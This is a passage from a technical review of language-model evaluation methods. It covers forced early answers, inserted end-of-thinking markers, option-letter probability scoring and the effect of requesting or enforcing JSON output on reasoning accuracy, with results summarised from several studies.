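A further test suggests that the model did most of its reasoning after the cut. On problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, free continuations from the 10 per cent cut were right 89.0 per cent of the time. A majority vote over eight solutions written from scratch was right on 87.6 per cent, so the opening tenth had contributed very little. The opening mattered more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where voting over fresh solutions scored 14 to 20 points below the method that Wang and Zhu built on continuations.

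If a model gets a problem wrong because it was forced to answer early, but would have solved it if allowed to finish, the lost benchmark point is a formatting artefact. This is true whether the answer was already hidden in the model or not yet worked out.

Appending a phrase to force an answer is defensible when the stop reason shows that the model ended its own reasoning. If a token limit ended it, the evaluator should raise the limit and generate again. Forcing an answer from partial reasoning measures how well the model answers after that much reasoning, which is useful to somebody who wants to stop models early. But when Wang and Zhu accepted the first forced answer that wasn't empty, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 82 to 34 per cent.

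### An inserted end-of-thinking marker

Software can close a reasoning block by inserting the end marker that the model would normally write, for instance when the model has used up its reasoning budget. The evaluator then assumes that the model will continue as if it had closed the block itself.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested this assumption on four reasoning models and five mathematics and science benchmarks. They used two published rules to decide where to insert the marker. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes "Wait", and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. DynaSoR prompts for trial answers at regular intervals and stops the reasoning once they agree.

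Koh and colleagues then counted how often the model wrote a second end marker. A model that has moved on to its answer has no reasoning block left to close, so a second marker suggests that it kept reasoning after the first. The table gives the percentage of replies with a second marker, averaged over the benchmarks. For the last column, the software inserted the marker at the start so that the model would skip reasoning.

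| Model | DEER | DynaSoR | Marker at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 | 60.3 |

Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-14B are the same size but behave very differently, so training probably matters as well as size. When the models closed the block themselves, they never wrote a second marker. After an insertion, how often they wrote one depended on how much reasoning the rule had removed. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, the rate was low when DEER removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40 per cent when it removed more than nine tenths.

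The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning. It contained nearly all occurrences of "Wait" and tended to be longer when the rule had removed more reasoning. In the affected replies of R1-Distill-14B on AIME under DEER, a median of 4,674 tokens came before the second marker and 463 after it. Software that treats everything after the first marker as the answer would therefore search mostly reasoning, including any intermediate results. A token limit meant for a short answer might also cut off such a reply before the answer.

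The last column matters when comparing a model with and without reasoning. With the marker at the start, QwQ-32B averaged 79.7 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent in normal use. But its supposed answers averaged 4,794 tokens and most replies contained a second marker, so the model had mostly reasoned after the marker instead of before it. The small difference in scores is therefore not good evidence that reasoning hardly helps this model.

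#### Why the reasoning continues

When a model computes a new token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight. Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted marker received too little weight, and tested this by adding a constant, α, to the marker's attention score at every later position. A token's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so α = 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to any other token by e⁴, or about 55.

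For R1-Distill-14B under DEER, this cut the share of replies with a second marker from 16.3 to 3.8 per cent and nearly halved answer length. Average accuracy rose from 73.3 to 75.1 per cent. But in the 99 MATH-500 replies where the model had originally kept reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9 to 79.8 per cent. The extra reasoning had apparently made up for some of what the early stop removed.

The team also tried simpler changes on the same interrupted solutions:

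| Change | Second marker | Average answer length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.3% | 1,252 tokens | 73.3% |
| insert the marker twice | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
| write a concluding phrase before the marker | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
| open an answer box after the marker | 1.6% | 136 | 74.2% |
| forbid a second marker | 0.0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |

Forbidding the second marker removed the symptom but also made the answers longer and less accurate. The concluding phrase worked much better, perhaps because it resembles how these models normally finish. In uninterrupted solutions, they often write the boxed answer just before closing the block.

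#### Forced answers as a record of the model's decisions

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on an answer by inserting the marker and an answer phrase after every sentence of reasoning and recording the model's answer each time. For Qwen3-4B, the recorded answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The researchers conclude that much of the reasoning comes after the decision.

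This reading holds only if the forced answer is the one the model currently favours. Wang and Zhu's examples show why it may not be. In the problem with f(x), such a record would show 4 as the model's decision, although every free continuation led to 256. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the recorded answers also switched and switched back within a few sentences, about three times per solution. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise and smooth them out.

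Records that show the final answer from the start are more convincing, because an unreliable reading probably wouldn't match it every time. About half of the multiple-choice questions had records like this. They suggest that the model didn't need its written reasoning for those questions, but not that it could answer harder ones without reasoning.

Inserting a marker is defensible when the evaluator wants to enforce the same reasoning budget on several models and says so. The software should then record which markers it inserted, write a concluding phrase before each one, and leave room for a long reply. If a second marker often follows the inserted one, the score doesn't measure performance at that budget, because the model has exceeded it.

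### Option-letter probabilities

Letter scoring, the method used in the original MMLU program, runs the model on the prompt only once. The software compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token and takes the most likely letter as the answer.

Suppose the notebook problem has the options A) 11.00, B) 12.50, C) 13.50 and D) 15.00. The table shows invented probabilities at two positions. The first is right after "Answer:" in a plain prompt with worked examples. The second is the start of the assistant's turn in a chat template, where the model is about to write "Let's break this down".

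| Next token | After "Answer:" | At the start of the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.00020 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.00010 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.00006 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.00004 |
| anything else | 0.20 | 0.99960 |

The scorer picks B, the right answer, at the first position and A at the second. If the software also divides each letter's probability by the sum of all four, B gets 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 at the first position and A gets 0.0002/0.0004 = 0.50 at the second. Both look like reasonably confident answers, but the division hides that the model was almost certain to write something other than one of the four letters at the second position.

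#### The wrong position behind a chat template

Verma found a dramatic case of this on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, took the test in four ways:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| chat template, no worked examples, generated answer | 77.2% |
| chat template, five examples, generated answer | 75.2% |
| plain prompt, five examples, option probabilities | 75.8% |
| chat template, letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

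The low score, 21.1 per cent, is slightly worse than guessing among four options. The first three scores are within two points of each other, even though one of them uses probabilities, so the low score came from combining that method with a chat template that did not reliably put the answer first.

The same kind of mismatch lowered the score by 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B but by only 1.6 on Mistral-7B. An evaluator who tested only Mistral-7B would have thought the mismatch harmless. Verma did not isolate why the models differed, so evaluators have no standard correction to apply.

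Two other studies show how much models differ at the start of a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 31 billion parameters put a probability of 0.995 on a single opening token on GSM8K. Forcing the model to begin with other likely tokens hardly changed how often it solved the problem, so the first token revealed little about the answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a whole number and measured the probability that they would give a valid one at a fixed position. With 30 numbers to choose from, that probability ranged from 0.21 to nearly 1 in the instruction-tuned set-ups kept for analysis. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it was below 0.0001, even after the software had written the opening of the reply.

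*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) argues that the relative probabilities of the answer letters remain meaningful if the model follows instructions reasonably well, even if it would have begun with filler such as "The answer is". Verma's result shows that this can't be taken for granted. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* also points out that "A" and "a" are different tokens for the same option. If B has a probability of 0.30, b 0.02, A 0.28 and a 0.10, then B is the most likely single token, but option A is more likely overall, by 0.38 to 0.32.

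#### Two methods, two rankings

In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues compared generated answers with letter probabilities on RedSage-Bench and on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions. They had already removed the faulty newline stop sequence from RedSage-Bench. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for five of the eight models.

| Model | RedSage-Bench, generated | RedSage-Bench, probability | MMLU-CS, generated | MMLU-CS, probability |
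|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0 | 73.8 | 66.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 49.0 |

On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 leads Gemma-4 by 40 points when the models write their answers but trails it by 27 when the software compares probabilities. Qwen3.6 also scores higher with written answers on one benchmark and with probabilities on the other, so an evaluator can't choose the best method for each model and use it on every benchmark. Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither method is always preferable.

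For most models, the two methods gave much closer scores on RedSage-Bench, with a median gap of 2.8 points. But agreement between the methods doesn't prove that both are right. GPT-OSS scored close to chance under both, yet it scored 86.4 per cent on CyberMetric, another multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge in the same audit. It is more likely that both methods failed to read its answers than that it knew almost none of the material.

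#### An answer to a different question

A model can also be about to give the correct answer to a different question in the prompt. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, built a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. The prompt then asks the model to predict how many of 100 readers would answer that question correctly if they had only a short note about the passage. The permitted predictions are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to them at the start of its reply.

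In one printed example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on the letter A and a total of about 5 × 10⁻¹² on the five permitted numbers. When the model could write freely, it answered the quoted question first, with "A", and then the evaluator's question on the next line, with "50". The software checked only the first position.

Guo and colleagues define option mass as the total probability of the permitted options' first tokens. In the notebook example, it was 0.80 after "Answer:" and 0.0004 at the start of the assistant's turn. With the prediction prompt, the median option mass was below one half for each of the nine models they tested. Deleting the quoted instruction stopped letters from being the most likely next token for the three Qwen3 models in the main comparison, which confirms that the instruction was the cause.

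They then had the software begin the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". This raised the median option mass above one half for every model. To see whether the predictions had also become more useful, they measured the AUC, the probability that a case where the reader was right gets a higher prediction than one where the reader was wrong. The average AUC over the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.49, about chance, to 0.62. The repaired predictions still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant prediction of 50 per cent, so making the options likely did not make the predictions accurate.

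A low option mass doesn't always make the comparison useless, either. lm-polygraph, a library for estimating a model's certainty, prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. With the Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of less than one in ten million, and the library's score ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues instead compared "True" directly with "False" at the same position, the AUC on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 0.47 to 0.86. A low option mass is therefore a reason to test the score against known answers before using or rejecting it.

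#### Spaces and shared first tokens

Tokenization causes further errors. Many models have one token for the letter B and another for a space followed by B. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and no space, the token with the space is usually the natural continuation, so software that looks up the token without it compares the wrong probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined the choice between these tokens in multiple-choice tests. Guo and colleagues cite it as showing that the choice can change accuracy by up to 11 per cent and alter the ranking of models.

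Longer options can also begin with the same token. Guo and colleagues put a space before each option in a rating task, which raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so they received identical scores despite the high option mass.

#### When the comparison is defensible

Letter probabilities work best with base models, a plain prompt and worked examples that end in "Answer:" and a letter. They suit tests of knowledge. On a reasoning test, they measure how well the model answers without a chain of thought, and the evaluator should say so when reporting the score. This applies especially to reasoning models, which normally start their output by opening a reasoning block.

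Guo and colleagues recommend a set of checks that take little time on a sample of questions:

1. Add up the probabilities of the options at the scored position, and look at which token is the likeliest overall.
2. Let the model continue freely from there, and read what it writes.
3. Confirm that the options begin with different tokens in the actual prompt, and look for a missing space at its end.
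4. If the options are unlikely, begin the reply with a suitable phrase, repeat the checks and test the new scores against known answers.

The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. Berriche and colleagues could not use it for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the services they used did not provide the necessary probabilities. A comparison that includes such models has to use generated answers for every model, since changing the scoring method can easily shift a score by more than the difference between two models.

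## Whether asking for JSON or another format lowers reasoning accuracy

An option letter is easy for software to read, but many tests need a number, a formula or several values. Evaluators often ask for these in JSON, a text format in which every piece of data has a name. The notebook reply might then look like this:

```
{"reasoning": "Notebooks: 4 × 2.75 = 11.00. Total: 11.00 + 1.50 = 12.50.",
 "answer": 12.50}
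```

A program can read the answer field in a JSON response without searching through the model's reasoning. XML, YAML, Markdown and LaTeX can label an answer in similar ways.

Requiring a format such as JSON might lower accuracy in two ways. The request in the prompt may change how the model reasons, for instance by making it write less. The software may also enforce the format through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. Evaluators can measure the two effects separately by requesting a format without enforcing it. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how large each effect is.

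### How constrained decoding changes the probabilities

The rules of a format form a grammar, G. At each position, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule in essentially this form:

p_G(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × [G allows xₜ]

The square bracket equals 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it is not, and ∝ means "proportional to".

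Suppose a model has to give the notebook total in an answer field without writing any reasoning first. The grammar demands a number, so it forbids the quotation mark that would open a text answer such as "$12.50". With invented probabilities for three possible next tokens, the mask has this effect:

| Next token | Model's own probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| quotation mark | 0.50 | 0 |
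| 11 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |

Now suppose that 12 always leads to 12.50, but that after 11 the model would write the sum "11.00 + 1.50" nine times in ten and stop at 11.00 one time in ten. A JSON number can begin with 11.00 but cannot continue with a plus sign, so the mask allows 11 and blocks the plus sign only when the model reaches it. The model then answers 11.00 with a probability of 0.60, and greedy decoding would produce that answer every time.

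The result changes if the software considers complete outputs. The model's own probability of writing 12.50 is 0.20, and its probability of writing 11.00 and stopping there is 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. Among the valid outputs, 12.50 therefore has a share of 0.20/0.23 = 0.87 and 11.00 a share of 0.13. This second method, called grammar-aligned decoding, samples an entire output x according to

p(x | valid) ∝ p(x) × [G allows x]

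Masking invalid tokens one at a time ignores how likely each remaining token is to lead to a valid ending, so the results differ from sampling the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. Sampling exactly from that restricted distribution is impractical because the software would have to account for every possible continuation. Researchers approximate it with repeated sampling.

The mask can change the output only where the model might break the format. If a model using greedy decoding would have written valid JSON anyway, a correctly built mask leaves its output unchanged.

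### The dispute over the first large losses

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested several small models on GSM8K and two other reasoning tasks, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, and in Shuffled Objects, it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

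| Model | Free text | JSON, fields left open | JSON, fields prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Asking for JSON without prescribing the fields lowered reasoning accuracy little or not at all for three of the four models. Accuracy fell most when the prompt also prescribed the fields.

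These losses probably had different causes. About 60 per cent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies to GSM8K contained parsing errors, which is close to its 64-point drop. A second call that repaired the syntax raised its scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no parsing errors on GSM8K and still lost 25 points.

Tam and colleagues found that part of GPT-3.5's poor performance on Last Letter came from the order of the fields in its replies. In JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure valid JSON, every reply put the answer field before the reason field. A model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the answer cannot help to find it. The test therefore measured answering without a chain of thought, even though each reply appeared to contain reasoning.

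When the models answered in ordinary language first and then converted the answer to the required format, most scored almost the same as they did with free text.

#### The reply from .txt

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the accuracy losses on behalf of .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding as "structured generation". The free-text and JSON prompts differed in more than format. In one Last Letter test with a very low JSON score, the prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" but no tool name, list of fields or mention of JSON.

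With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher when the software enforced the format. Its accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.78 on GSM8K, from 0.73 to 0.77 on Last Letter and from 0.41 to 0.44 on Shuffled Objects. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so its four-point gain is about six more correct answers.

Kurt also re-scored one set of Last Letter outputs that the original researchers had stored. Accuracy was 0.35 with a strict text pattern, 0.57 with the researchers' model-based extractor, and 0.61 with a more flexible set of patterns. The strict pattern had rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E" because of the hyphens. Changing only the extractor therefore moved the score by up to 26 percentage points, more than many of the disputed format effects.

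The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but it published its code, so others could check the results.

#### An independent re-run

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, ran that code and noticed that on GSM8K and Last Letter, even the supposedly unstructured prompt showed examples in JSON and asked for JSON. The two conditions differed only in whether the software enforced the format, so the comparison measured the effect of enforcing JSON but not the effect of asking for it.

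Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the unstructured condition used plain text. The conclusion still held for Llama-3-8B. The model scored 79.5 per cent on GSM8K with enforced JSON and 80.0 per cent with plain text, and it scored slightly higher with JSON on the other two tasks.

GPT-4o-mini gave a more mixed picture. The table compares plain text with JSON that the provider's software forced into a given set of fields.

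| Task | Plain text, no examples | Enforced JSON, no examples | Plain text, three examples | Enforced JSON, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.3% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Last Letter | 87.3% | 87.3% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | 95.1% | 89.8% | 92.7% | 65.9% |

JSON and plain text gave about equal accuracy on two tasks. On Shuffled Objects, accuracy was lower with JSON, by 5 points without worked examples and 27 points with them, and further changes to the prompt did not eliminate the gap. The plain-text extractor was slightly more lenient, but that seems unlikely to explain a 27-point difference.

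In the re-run, good prompts removed much of the original accuracy loss. The re-run can't identify the cause of the remaining loss, because the request for a format and its enforcement changed together.

### Separating the request from the decoder

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish the two effects. They tested six models with downloadable weights, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four commercial models. The reasoning questions came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with a place for the reasoning as well as the answer.

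The main conditions were these:

| Condition | Prompt | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Free | question only | unrestricted |
| Requested | question, grammar and two examples | unrestricted |
| Enforced | question, grammar and two examples | masks forbidden tokens |
| Two calls | question only, then a request to reformat the answer | unrestricted or masked |

The difference between "free" and "requested" shows how much the prompt lowers accuracy. The prompt is identical in "requested" and "enforced", so any further loss comes from the decoder. The researchers also tried prompts with only the grammar or only the examples, and neither removed the loss.

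#### Seventy-two losses and four gains

Testing six models with downloadable weights on three tasks, with four formats and two decoder settings, gives 144 comparisons between a format and free text. The difference was statistically significant in 76 of them, and in 72 of those the format lowered accuracy. If formats had no effect, one would expect about seven significant differences, with gains and losses about equally common.

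Requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt merely requested the format, and the other three showed it only when the format was enforced.

Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent, but accuracy did not rise. Lee and colleagues counted right answers even when their format was invalid, so broken JSON alone does not explain the losses in accuracy.

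Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, across all three tasks for every prompt that mentioned a format. The commercial models are in the last four rows.

| Model | Free text | Change when requested | Change when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
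| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a specific format, and on average they gained a little. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this comes from special training on structured output or from something else.

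Enforcing the format was harmless for two of the models but not for GPT-5.4-nano. On MATH-500, an XML grammar lowered its score by 59 points. The model put sentences such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." in the answer field instead of doing the calculation. An older model, GPT-5-nano, scored 86.7 per cent with the same prompt and grammar. GPT-5.4-nano did not have this problem with JSON, so its training may have covered enforced JSON but not other enforced formats.

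Enforcing the format through the decoder also lowered accuracy more on some tasks than the overall average suggests. For JSON on MATH-500, the six downloadable models lost an average of 6.6 points from the request and another 4.3 from enforcement. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 22.8 when the decoder enforced it. An evaluator who enforces JSON on a mathematics test with such a model therefore needs to account for the decoder's effect.

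#### Shorter working and a scoring error

Asking for a format may lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of replies, the structured reply was shorter than the free one 71 per cent of the time, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, and the difficulty of the question may affect both length and accuracy.

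The models gave wrong answers in a structured format to about a quarter of the questions they answered correctly in free text, 24.1 per cent when the format was requested and 25.9 per cent when it was enforced. These rates overstate the harm because the models answered each question once with random sampling, so some correct answers would also have become wrong on a second attempt in free text.

About a third of the apparent loss on MATH-500 came from errors in extracting answers. A fixed extraction rule, which missed correct answers more often when they were inside format markup, gave an average loss of 10.1 points. When a model judge compared each answer with the reference instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points. The corrected scores still show a loss, and the multiple-choice tasks, which used no judge, support the same conclusion.

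#### Answering first and formatting afterwards

When two calls are used, the model first solves the problem without any mention of a format, then rewrites its answer into the required format. Compared with a single structured reply, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two. The average gain was 6.8 points.

That is more than the average loss, and in some cases the two-call score was higher than the free-text score. Changing only the format cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the second call must sometimes have done more, perhaps by choosing a final answer where the first reply had left it unclear.

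Thinking mode similarly separates reasoning from formatting within one reply, because the model reasons in its own block before it starts the JSON. It significantly improved 43 of the 72 combinations but worsened 11. Less than 3 per cent of the sentences in the thinking blocks mentioned anything to do with the format, so the models mostly used the blocks to work on the problem.

Both remedies suggest that the models could still solve the problems. The loss is therefore a formatting artefact, though one that re-scoring cannot undo.

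### An experiment that places the cost in the decoder

A smaller experiment in 2026 led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Three models with thinking mode off answered 200 GSM8K problems in free text, with a request for JSON, and with JSON enforced. Each condition had five runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Free | Requested | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
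| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for the format raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it in the decoder then lowered all three scores, by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. On these figures, enforcement is the main cause of the loss.

In an early run of the experiment, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2 per cent in free text because thinking mode was on and the token limit cut off its replies. Such a baseline makes any comparison between formats meaningless.

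The conclusion about the decoder depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B. Without that model, enforcement lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, not far from the 1.6 in the larger study. The larger study tested no Llama models, so it has no result to compare with the most striking one in the smaller experiment.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, but with opposite results. Asking for JSON raised its score by 4.2 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 9.1 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 problems are much harder, but the studies also used different prompts, fields and scoring methods. Having an answer field that was easy to read may itself have raised the GSM8K score, if the extractor missed some answers in free text.

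The result for Llama-3.1-8B did not hold for its closest relative, Llama-3-8B. In Castillo's test, Llama-3-8B scored about the same on GSM8K with and without enforced JSON. The two tests also used different grammars and different software to apply them, so the difference in results may not come from the models.

### Mostly null results with GPT-4o

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested whether format had any effect when the prompts otherwise matched. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks, including GSM8K, Last Letter, Shuffled Objects and program compilation. Every prompt asked for two parts, reasoning and answer, in plain text, JSON, XML or YAML. They did not use constrained decoding in their main experiment.

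They repeated each comparison with four versions of the instruction that gives the model its role, and combined the results so that they wouldn't depend on one prompt. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 cases.

The 48 cases are really 24 combinations of task and format, each of which they classified at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the format had an effect in two combinations. At 0.1, it had an effect in three:

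| Task and format | Plain text | Structured | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled Objects, JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.030 |
| Last Letter, YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% | 0.039 |
| Program compilation, YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% | 0.051 |

One of these effects is a gain in accuracy. In 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, so these results are little evidence that asking for a specific format generally lowers accuracy.

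A p-value above the threshold does not prove that the format had no effect. On a test of computer operations, GPT-4o's score rose from 25 to 33 per cent with JSON, but this counted as no effect because the p-value was 0.179. The test was too imprecise to show whether JSON made a difference. On GSM8K, GPT-4o already scored about 95 per cent, so the problems may have been too easy to reveal a loss of accuracy.

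Yuan and colleagues also found that small models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 cases, while the reasoning model o3 was consistently resilient. This agrees with the larger study's finding that the loss of accuracy depends on the model, but neither study shows how much is due to size and how much to training.

### Hard problems and long lists of fields

Differences in problem difficulty and in the requested fields may explain much of the disagreement. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500. Fan used three prompts: a short instruction to think step by step; a request for JSON with separate fields for, among other things, the known values, the approach, and each step with a check; and a request for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose. The third prompt shows how much of the loss in accuracy comes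 from requiring that analysis rather than from requiring JSON.

| Model | Brief request | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On GSM8K, the same JSON request changed no model's score by more than 4 points. On the hard problems, it lowered Haiku's score by 36 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 28. With detailed prose, their scores fell by only 8 or 9 points.

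Haiku lost accuracy mostly because its JSON replies were so long that a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 per cent of them. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy rose to 84.0 per cent, less than 5 points below its accuracy with the brief request. GPT-4o-mini's loss must have another cause, because its replies never reached the limit and raising it brought almost no improvement.

Fan suggests that formatting and reasoning compete for the model's limited capacity, because it has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field names while solving the problem. The experiments do not measure this competition directly, but they do show that the amount of structure matters. With a single reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 58.3 per cent, about the same as or better than in free text. This is consistent with the tests by Lee and colleagues, in which the formats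 had only a few fields and Haiku lost almost no accuracy.

Stronger models may also lose a little accuracy on problems near the limit of their ability. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on 133 AIME problems fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent when it was asked for JSON, a net loss of seven problems that was not statistically significant.

One unstable result is a reason for caution about the whole set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 per cent with the detailed JSON in one batch, but 60 and 63 per cent when Fan repeated the test later. Scores for the other formats stayed stable. Fan attributes the change to the provider's servers, but outsiders cannot verify this.

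### What would decide between the explanations

The studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. A short request for JSON barely lowers accuracy for capable models on easy problems, but it often costs smaller models several points on hard ones. It is still unclear how much enforcing the format adds to this loss, and for which models.

An experiment could answer this question by giving the same models easy and hard problems with the output format left free, requested or enforced. It should include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, because the current disagreement comes from their results. If Llama's 25-point accuracy loss persisted with another grammar and another constrained-decoding program, the model would be the likely cause. If the loss disappeared, the original grammar or software would be a better explanation.

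In every condition, the reasoning field should also come first and have no tight length limit, and the token limit should be the same and high enough for the longest format. A judge that accepts correct answers in any format would prevent the extractor from favouring one condition. None of the experiments described here combines all of these features.

### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

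Some formats lower accuracy by removing the chain of thought. When Fan asked for JSON containing only an answer, GPT-4o scored 17.0 per cent on the hard problems, compared with 58.7 per cent when the JSON also had a reasoning field. The other three models lost much less. Fan did not enforce the format, so those models may have written some working outside the JSON.

Forced function calling, in which the model must reply by filling in the inputs of a software function, had a stronger effect. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote no reasoning in this mode and scored 10 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in free text. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57 per cent overall.

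Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, give a theoretical reason why such formats limit a model. Their proof makes three main assumptions:

- The model has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is.
- The precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
- The grammar allows a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no".

If the set of allowed outputs is finite, the model can write only a bounded number of tokens before it has to finish. Anything it computes can then also be computed by TC⁰ circuits, which are simple circuits with a fixed depth and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. These circuits probably cannot decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way connections. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, so the restricted model can solve it in general only if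 TC⁰ and NL are equal, which most theorists doubt.

This limit comes from the restriction on the output, not the model's design, because a model that may write intermediate steps does not have it. Earlier work had shown that for any procedure a computer can carry out in a polynomial number of steps, some such model can imitate it by writing one token per step.

Banerjee and colleagues restore this ability by changing the grammar to

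G′ → R G

where R is a free reasoning text and G the original format for the answer. Their software lets the model reason without restrictions and turns on the mask only for the parts that need a strict form. On two tests that require formulas or logical statements, this scored up to 10 points higher than both ordinary constrained decoding and free generation.

The theorem does not explain most of the losses in this section. It concerns what the best possible model could do as inputs grow without limit, and implies little about how a trained model performs on a short word problem. It also does not apply to JSON with an open-ended reasoning field, because such a grammar allows infinitely many outputs. It does apply to answer-only formats and, strictly speaking, to reasoning fields with a fixed maximum length, such as the 250 characters Kurt allowed on Last Letter. That limit leaves enough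 room to work through four names but would be too short for a long proof.

### Where a format helps

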